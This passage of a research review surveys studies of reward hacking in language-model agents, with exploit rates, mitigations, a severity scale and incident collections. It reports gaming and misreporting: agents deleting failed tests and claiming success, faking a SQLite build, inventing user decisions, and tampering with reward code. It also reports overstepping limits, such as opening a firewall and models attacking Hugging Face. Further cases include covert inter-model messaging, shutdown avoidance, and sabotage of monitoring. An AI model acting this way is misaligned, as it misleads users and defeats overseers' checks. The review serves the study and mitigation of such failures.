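Thaman found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mostly on supervised examples, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is a different model from R1, went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning and had a rate of 13.9%. The gap was between 11 and 16 points on every type of job. The two models differ in all of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

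The 56% rise in one study and the 23-fold rise in the other also mean little without the starting rates. V3 hardly ever gamed Thaman's tasks, so almost any increase would look very large in relative terms.

Thaman points to a similar pattern at other companies, such as the rise from GPT-4o to OpenAI's reasoning models. The Anthropic comparison is less convincing because it depends on treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more of a reasoning model than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is debatable. Without that assumption, the comparison shows only that the newer model had the lower rate.

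### Training on a flawed score

Companies rarely release enough about their training for outsiders to watch gaming develop. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) watched it develop on a small scale by converting DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds into text for language models. As in the original gridworlds, the agent receives an observed reward, while a separate hidden reward tracks what the designers intended.

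The first test used four models that had not been trained on the worlds. In one world, a short route to the goal crosses a tile that reduces the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward always includes the penalty. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one over 100 episodes, and the other three models had similar gaps.

These first results are weak evidence of gaming, because the prompt gave the grid, the agent's identity and the possible moves, but no goal or reward. A model that took the short route may have guessed wrong about what mattered. In a text version of the CoastRunners problem, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps, but it also scored poorly on the observed reward, at 9.4 out of about 50.

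When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that the goal was to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. A reasoning version of the model scored 48.4 without being told the goal. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that ambiguity isn't the main cause of the failure. But the Instruct model's observed reward was still only 6.8, so it may just have been bad at the game.

Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward alone. Before training, all the models scored close to the minimum and showed no gap between the observed and hidden rewards. After training in the boat race, the two largest models earned an observed reward of about 22 by stepping back and forth over an arrow, while the hidden reward ended near zero.

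In the supervisor world, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one. The hidden reward improved a lot, but less than the observed reward did. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires the true reward to fall below its starting level, so this result wouldn't count.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried several changes to training that left the reward alone:

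- giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes;
- prompting the model to explore and to question the obvious move;
- letting it see its last ten steps instead of two;
- adding a bonus for more random outputs.

None of these stopped the exploits. The exploration prompt delayed them, and a larger randomness bonus made the outputs incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the exploits persisted because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model tries. The models found a rewarding loop almost at once and never completed a lap, so the algorithm had no better behaviour to reinforce.

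Recontextualization also leaves the score unchanged, but it changes the prompts used in training (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025, *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification*). The model writes its replies to a prompt that discourages gaming. Training then updates the model as if it had written them in response to a prompt that permits gaming. For example, the model might write a program after being told to "write a general solution, even if a test fails", but the update would pair that program with "do whatever passes the tests". The model learns to write general solutions even when the prompt permits gaming.

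Azarbal and colleagues found that this reduces gaming without a better scoring method. That is useful when developers know that a score has flaws but can't find them all. The approach depends on the discouraging prompt working at least some of the time. If the model games the score under both prompts, training will still reinforce the gaming. In the gridworlds, a prompt alone made little lasting difference.

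### Reasoning effort, harder work and bad examples

Having a model reason longer at inference time affects gaming rates much less than reasoning training does. In principle, the extra reasoning might stop gaming that happens without deliberation, but it should help a model succeed at gaming that requires planning.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning effort (2,480 and 16,000 tokens for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All six gamed more at high effort, and OpenAI's models showed the largest increases. The intervals at the two settings overlapped for three of the six models. If effort made no difference, all six rates would rise by chance about one time in 64, so effort probably has a small effect.

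Results varied a lot around the average. Every model gamed less at high reasoning effort in at least one setting. In the sales task, more reasoning lowered the Claude models' rates but raised those of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with reasoning turned off. Developers therefore can't count on either more or less reasoning to reduce gaming.

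Making tasks harder has a more consistent effect. Thaman made a hard version of each step, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest runs needed a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, going from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be conclusive by itself, but it illustrates how a model that uses no exploits on easy tasks may still use them on hard ones.

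Exploit rates also rose when Thaman linked steps into chains, with a sharp jump at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks on data hidden from the model. Thaman suggests that models take more shortcuts once they can't verify their own work. A longer chain also gives a model more chances to cheat, but that alone would produce a steadier rise.

Agents can become much more likely to cheat after seeing another agent do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated.

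Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it, since 34% still cheated. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a different problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. Developers who run agents in teams should therefore remove detected cheats from the shared record instead of only marking them as rejected. Cheating rates may also be far higher in teams than among agents tested alone.

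### Exits, prohibitions and fewer openings

Some gaming happens because a model has no acceptable way to stop. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offered one in the data-entry and programming settings, where the task is impossible. In data entry, they instructed the model to skip any task it couldn't solve. In programming, the model could enter a command that ended the run.

The exit considerably lowered the rates of OpenAI's and xAI's models, but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher. It worked best in data entry, where every model's rate fell below 3% except Grok's, which was 7%. Rates fell less in the programming settings. ImpossibleBench showed a similar split between OpenAI's models and Claude Opus 4.1.

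They also tested explicit prohibitions in all eight settings, such as telling the model not to hardcode test cases or not to withhold the rating link from unhappy customers. The prohibitions lowered the gaming rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting, but the programming settings again changed less, even though the prompt named the exact exploit.

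Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect prohibitions to help less in real use, because a developer can't prohibit exploits that nobody has thought of. Giving the model a way to give up on a task avoids that problem, because the developer only needs to know that the task might be impossible. This takes little effort, but the developer should check that the model doesn't start giving up on tasks it could have done.

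A developer can remove opportunities for exploits instead of relying on the model not to use them. Thaman hardened the test environment by randomising intermediate results, checking each step, protecting the grading files and limiting what the model could read. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The starting exploit rate is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 rates on standard tasks, so it probably includes chains or harder versions. The stable success rate suggests that the models could usually do the work without the shortcuts.

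No single measure produced the whole improvement. Stricter boundaries around the grader cut exploits by 41.5%, and limiting file access cut them by 36.9%. Models may also find new ways to exploit the environment, as BenchJack did. A low rate in a hardened environment is weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a less protected one.

### Why newer models have lower rates

On Thaman's standard tasks, the rate for Anthropic's models fell from 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0% for the 4.5 models. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had the lowest rate. Newer models don't always have lower rates, though. AISI measured 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

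The simplest explanation is that companies trained their models not to game and the training worked. But models may also have become better at recognising what graders reward. Graders used to reward any program that passed the tests. If they now penalise hardcoded answers, a model that optimises only for its grade will stop hardcoding wherever it predicts that a grader will detect it. Its exploit rate in tests would then fall, as it would if the model had become more honest.

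Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) studied this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They took versions from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used made-up documents to teach each version that its grader's preferences differed from those of its users or developers, then observed which it followed. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026), o3 increasingly followed its grader as the run went on.

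This result makes the second explanation plausible, because it shows that ordinary capability training can make a model more attentive to its grader. It doesn't show that the explanation is right for newer models, because Højmark and colleagues worked with one older model and their run left out the safety training that companies now add.

Thaman's results on harder tasks suggest a third explanation, that the tests have become easier for the models. Exploit rates rose when honest work took more steps, so they should fall when a more capable model finds the same work easier. The rate on a fixed set of tasks could then fall even if the model would cheat just as readily on work it finds difficult. Running harder versions alongside the standard ones, as Thaman did, would help detect this.

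Cheating has probably fallen on tasks like those in the tests, whatever the cause. A user should expect less cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra than from Gemini 3.8 Flash on an ordinary job that resembles one of Gray Swan's scenarios. The explanations make different predictions for hard tasks and for work that nobody seems likely to check.

Records of real use are the best place to check whether gaming is also becoming rarer outside tests, because they contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. In one session that Zhang collected, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete. Zhang's 2% covers only severe cases and doesn't establish a trend. Repeating the count with newer models, on work of similar difficulty, would show whether there is one.

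## Grading how severe an instance is

An exploit rate can mislead about severity because it counts a padded essay and an invented laboratory result as one case each. In the public portion of Zhang's data from real coding sessions, agents oversold their work (made it sound more complete or better checked than it was) 34.7% of the time and weakened a review or monitoring step without permission 14.7% of the time. Although overselling was more than twice as common overall, severe cases of the two were about equally common, at 1.8% and 1.9% of sessions.

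### What makes one instance worse than another

Quality lost is the difference in quality between the answer the user got and the best honest answer the model could have given. The one-word reply "config" scored 1 where a real explanation scored 7, so nearly all the quality was lost. But the reply did little damage, because anyone can see that it explains nothing.

Gaming can also harm people who never used the model. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. A quality rating of the models' test answers would not reflect the harm to these victims.

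Reversibility depends partly on luck. A deleted file costs a minute if there is a backup and may cost weeks if there isn't.

Concealment makes the other kinds of damage worse, because people can't repair what they don't know about. METR grades it separately in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Each case gets one grade for overreach and one for deception, both based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five cases involved some of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs.

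A user may also fail to notice gaming that nobody tried to hide. A shallow analysis of a hard question can pass for a good one indefinitely, whereas a broken program usually fails within minutes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports an impression, based on experience rather than measurement, that models barely try on tasks that are very hard to check. If so, gaming is most common on the tasks where users are least likely to notice it.

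### A four-level scale

It helps to record these dimensions separately and then give each instance one overall level.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | The user sees the problem at once and loses a few minutes | An essay reaches 300 words with filler |
| 2. Minor | The work needs redoing, but the user finds out soon and nothing else depends on it | A program prints the expected test outputs and fails on the user's first real input |
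| 3. Significant | The user probably won't notice for some time, or repairs take hours | An agent deletes a test that it couldn't convert and reports the conversion as complete |
| 4. Severe | Someone suffers serious or irreversible harm, or makes an important decision based on something false | A model invents the result of a toxicity test, and a company goes ahead with the chemical |

An instance gets the highest level it reaches on any dimension. If the agent in the third example had said it deleted the test, the case would drop to level 2. If someone at the company had checked the toxicity result the same day and discarded it, that case would drop to level 3.

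Zhang uses a simpler rule with two grades. A case is severe if its consequences were serious or the agent's conduct was flagrant. In one session, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user questions, but all sixteen calls to it came back empty. The agent made up the user's answers, saved them as decisions for other agents to follow, and presented a summary of them. The user was baffled, but the agent's changes were easy to undo. This is still severe under Zhang's rubric because the agent invented a record of someone else's choices.

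That rule is sensible for deciding which transcripts to read, but it mixes how much damage was done with how badly the agent behaved. On the four-level scale, the invented decisions are level 2 if the evaluator counts only what happened, and level 3 or 4 if the evaluator counts what could have happened had the user not objected. Both approaches are defensible, as long as the evaluator picks one in advance. For tests in a simulated environment, only grading by potential damage makes sense, because the agent can't do any real damage.

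### Deleted tests and a fake program

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven frontier models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. Each model got ten administration jobs in a row and could see the results of the automatic tests for each job. The study looked for power-seeking, such as a model giving itself extra privileges, and found little of it. It found more specification gaming, particularly in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini.

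GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns failing to configure a server for storing code, and then deleted the test script. In a real company, the first person to use the server would discover that it didn't work, and someone could probably restore the script from a backup. The instance is level 2 if the model admits what it did, and level 3 if it reports the job as finished.

When GPT-5 mini couldn't build SQLite, a widely used database program, it read the tests, wrote a fake program that gave the right answers to their specific queries, and added dummy files to satisfy another check. This is at least level 3 because the fake program has the right name, is in the right place, and passes its tests, so the failure might first appear much later, in other software that relies on it. If that software lost customers' records as a result, the case would be level 4. The model wrote its plan in its reasoning, so a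 person would have caught it by reading the log, but not by looking only at the test results.

The model could have honestly said "I couldn't build it". The user would have had no working database program either way, so the exploit didn't reduce the quality of the result, and all of its harm comes from misleading the user. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on difficult jobs after four or five turns and never opened the test files. Its failures were visible, although it completed at most 43% of its jobs, compared with up to 75% for GPT-5.2.

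Azarm and colleagues also describe a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't diagnose a network fault, so it wrote a firewall configuration that accepted all traffic. The connection may then work perfectly, giving the user no reason to look further, but the computer has lost a safeguard. Level 3 is more appropriate than a minor grade because undoing the change, though it takes only one line, doesn't recover any data that has already leaked.

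### Expected loss, and what the average hides

The expected loss per answer is the exploit rate multiplied by the average loss per gamed answer. If a model games 10% of its answers and each of these loses 0.5 rating points, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.05 points. If another model games only 1% of its answers but each of these loses 8 points, the expected loss is 0.01 × 8, or 0.08 points, which is 60% higher.

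Losses this small are hard to see in an average rating. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, it takes about 2,400 of them to reduce the margin of error to 0.08. But reading 300 random answers from the second model gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of its 8-point failures.

Ratings also limit how severe an answer can appear. On a scale of 1 to 10, no answer can lose more than 9 points, so one that wastes an afternoon can score the same as one that poisons someone. Raters who don't spot a fabrication may even give it a high mark, as they could with the invented stories in the college essays. For serious cases, a better unit is the time or money it would take to repair the harm.

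Suppose an evaluator grades 10,000 answers from each of two models and estimates the repair time for each level:

| Level | Repair time per case | Cases, model A | Cases, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 900 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 5 hours | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 100 hours | 0 | 1 |
| Exploit rate | | 10% | 1% |
| Average cost per answer | | 0.39 minutes | 0.97 minutes |

Model B looks far worse on average, but 62% of its repair time comes from a single answer. Without that answer, its average would be 0.37 minutes, slightly better than model A's. The comparison therefore depends on one answer in 10,000 and on a rough guess that repairing it would take 100 hours.

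Model A had no level 4 cases in 10,000 answers, but by the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 100 hours per case, that rate would add 1.8 minutes per answer, more than four times model A's measured average. Evaluators should therefore publish the average, the count at each level, and a description of every level 4 case. Readers who would assign 1,000 hours to a severe case can then redo the calculation.

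Companies face the same difficulty with their own models. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking task that cannot be solved within the rules.

### Checking that raters agree on severity

Two people usually find it easier to agree that an agent deleted a test than to agree on how much the deletion matters. Checking whether graders agree on severity requires at least two people to grade the same instances independently, using the written scale.

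Suppose two raters grade ten instances and agree on seven. If they are one level apart on the other three, Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with squared differences between levels, is about 0.9. If one rater assigns level 1 and the other assigns level 4 on each of those three, alpha is about zero, even though raw agreement is still 70%.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in real coding sessions where a developer corrected or objected to something an agent had done, and to grade the damage. GPT-5.4 graded 90.50% of the episodes as causing only extra effort or lost trust, 8.44% as causing damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07% (11 episodes) as causing damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do, for instance by rewriting a project's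 history and deleting unsaved work.

Two researchers also graded 100 random episodes. They agreed on severity in 71% of them. After they settled their differences, the judge matched their verdict in only 64%.

These figures cast doubt on the 90.50%. If the two researchers had used the levels in the same proportions as the judge, they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. They must have used the other levels considerably more often than the judge did. The judge presumably put about 90 of the 100 episodes at "effort or trust only", but only 64 of its grades were correct, so the researchers could have put at most about 74 there. The published figures don't show whether they graded the rest as more or less serious.

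A random sample is also nearly useless for checking the top level. With 11 such episodes in 16,118, a sample of 100 has about a 7% chance of containing one or more. It is better to sample separately from each level and have people read every case the judge calls severe and some of those just below.

Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the developer objected, so even perfect grading would leave out gaming that fooled the developer. They also warn that the low damage doesn't prove the agents are safe. Among problems that the conversation showed being resolved, 91.49% required an objection from the developer, so people were catching problems before they spread.

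### What 3,607 complaints can tell us

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains a public collection of 3,607 users' reports of AI agents misbehaving. The reports come from places such as GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the forum Hacker News. A language model labelled each one by type and by harm.

| Harm | Meaning | Reports | Share |
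|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | Rating missing or unreadable | 27 | 0.7% |

Despite the site's name, only 217 of the reports (6.0%) have the label "reward hacking". Adding "metric spoofing" and "test tampering" brings the total to at most 349 (9.7%), since one report can have several labels. Far more reports concern agents that were overeager (43.4%) or destructive (17.2%). The write-up of the same title calls the whole collection examples of reward hacking, on the theory that overeagerness also comes from training that rewarded finishing the task above all. That may be true, but a user's complaint can't show what caused the behaviour. The harm figures cover all the misbehaviour, so they don't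 show that 3.4% of reward hacking is severe.

The 3.4% figure also can't be taken as the share of all misbehaviour that is severe, because people are much more likely to post about a deleted database than about a padded paragraph. Suppose that users report one in 20 severe incidents and one in 1,000 negligible ones. The collection has one severe report for every 12 negligible ones, so the true ratio would be about one to 600. Concealment has the opposite effect, because people don't report fabrications they haven't noticed. Nobody knows how many sessions produced these reports, so the collection can't be used to estimate any rate of misbehaviour.

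The site describes its entries as "reports, not verified events". Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, require stronger evidence. They searched X for posts with screenshots of conversations with AI systems or links to them, and found 698 incidents in six months that showed an AI system acting covertly, against its user's wishes, or both. Links are hard to fake, though screenshots aren't. They point out that databases built on news stories favour incidents that are novel, emotional or deadly, and so tend to miss technical ones. Their own method has a similar weakness because it depends on what people choose to post.

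Collections like these are most useful for finding out what can go wrong, and for supplying real examples to test a severity scale on.

### Does mild gaming lead to worse?

If learning to pad essays made a model more likely to fabricate results, a level 1 exploit in training would do far more harm than wasting a few minutes of a reader's time. Researchers have tested this by training models to game specifications in small ways and then giving them the chance to do something worse.

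In an early test, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a model in a series of settings where it could earn reward dishonestly, first by agreeing with a user's politics and later by ticking off unfinished tasks on a checklist. The model then got access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. It altered this code in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%) and tried to hide the change in seven of them. A model that had not been through the series never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter users lowered the rate a lot, but not to zero.

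The two models do differ, but tampering was very rare and the set-up favoured it. Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private space for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how models in everyday use would behave.

Later experiments produced much larger effects. One used a data set of 8,993 model-written tasks, graded by how much harm the exploit would do. In one task, a drone surveying a burnt warehouse earns a point for each hot spot it finds, and can score more by starting fires with its own torch. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the highest-reward answers to about 750 tasks, including answers that used exploits that did only minor harm. On tasks where the exploit did serious harm, its rate of successful gaming rose from 28% to 78%. When the training tasks had no oversight, the rate of gaming that required evading oversight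 still rose from 23% to 50%.

However, all the tasks had the same structure, and each prompt spelled out how the reward worked. GPT-4.1 may have learned something as narrow as "in prompts like this, choose whatever scores highest". The harm grades were also closer together than intended. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the "very minor" tasks 2.2 on average and the "very serious" ones 4.1.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect reaches conduct unrelated to scores. After training on about a thousand examples of gaming on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions, GPT-4.1 sometimes wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and tried to avoid being shut down. A narrow habit of picking the highest score doesn't explain this. But the model had learned by imitating written examples,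 whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to find exploits itself.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real training. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat and, according to Rogero, also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only chats would have thought the problem was solved.

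When the training prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely went away. The exploits were the same with or without this permission, so they can't be the whole cause of the misconduct. One plausible explanation is that a model trained to cheat against instructions learns that it is the kind of model that breaks rules, while a model that cheats with permission doesn't. Rogero notes that researchers still don't understand well why the method works, and that later work has found gaps in it.

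The effect also seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports an attempt to produce gaming through reinforcement learning, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, which was harder than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry gaming over from one coding problem to another, because OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily in separate experiments.

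Together, these experiments show that learning to game can make a model behave worse in other ways, but not how often that happens in the models people use. The researchers supplied the exploits or made them easy to find, and deliberately rewarded them, whereas companies try to remove such exploits and mix in a lot of other training. Shaffer Shane and colleagues make a similar point about scheming experiments, which can show that a model is capable of a behavior without showing that it is inclined to do it.

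In OpenAI's training, a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI used some of the resulting answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning the creatures. The exploit spread from model to model but remained harmless.

The other case ended in the attack on Hugging Face. Rogero reports that for over two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system, at first to pass messages to each other and later to gain control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. The company closed the loopholes and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate. The attacks followed soon after. This would be expected if training had reinforced the earlier exploits, but no comparison model was trained without them. The models were also highly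 capable, and the write-up of the user reports notes that OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests for the test.

The same exploit can deserve a different response depending on where it occurs. A padded essay sent to one user is level 1. If the same padding earns full reward in a training run, the developer should fix the reward or change the prompt before continuing, because doing so takes little work and nobody can yet predict which models will generalize the habit.
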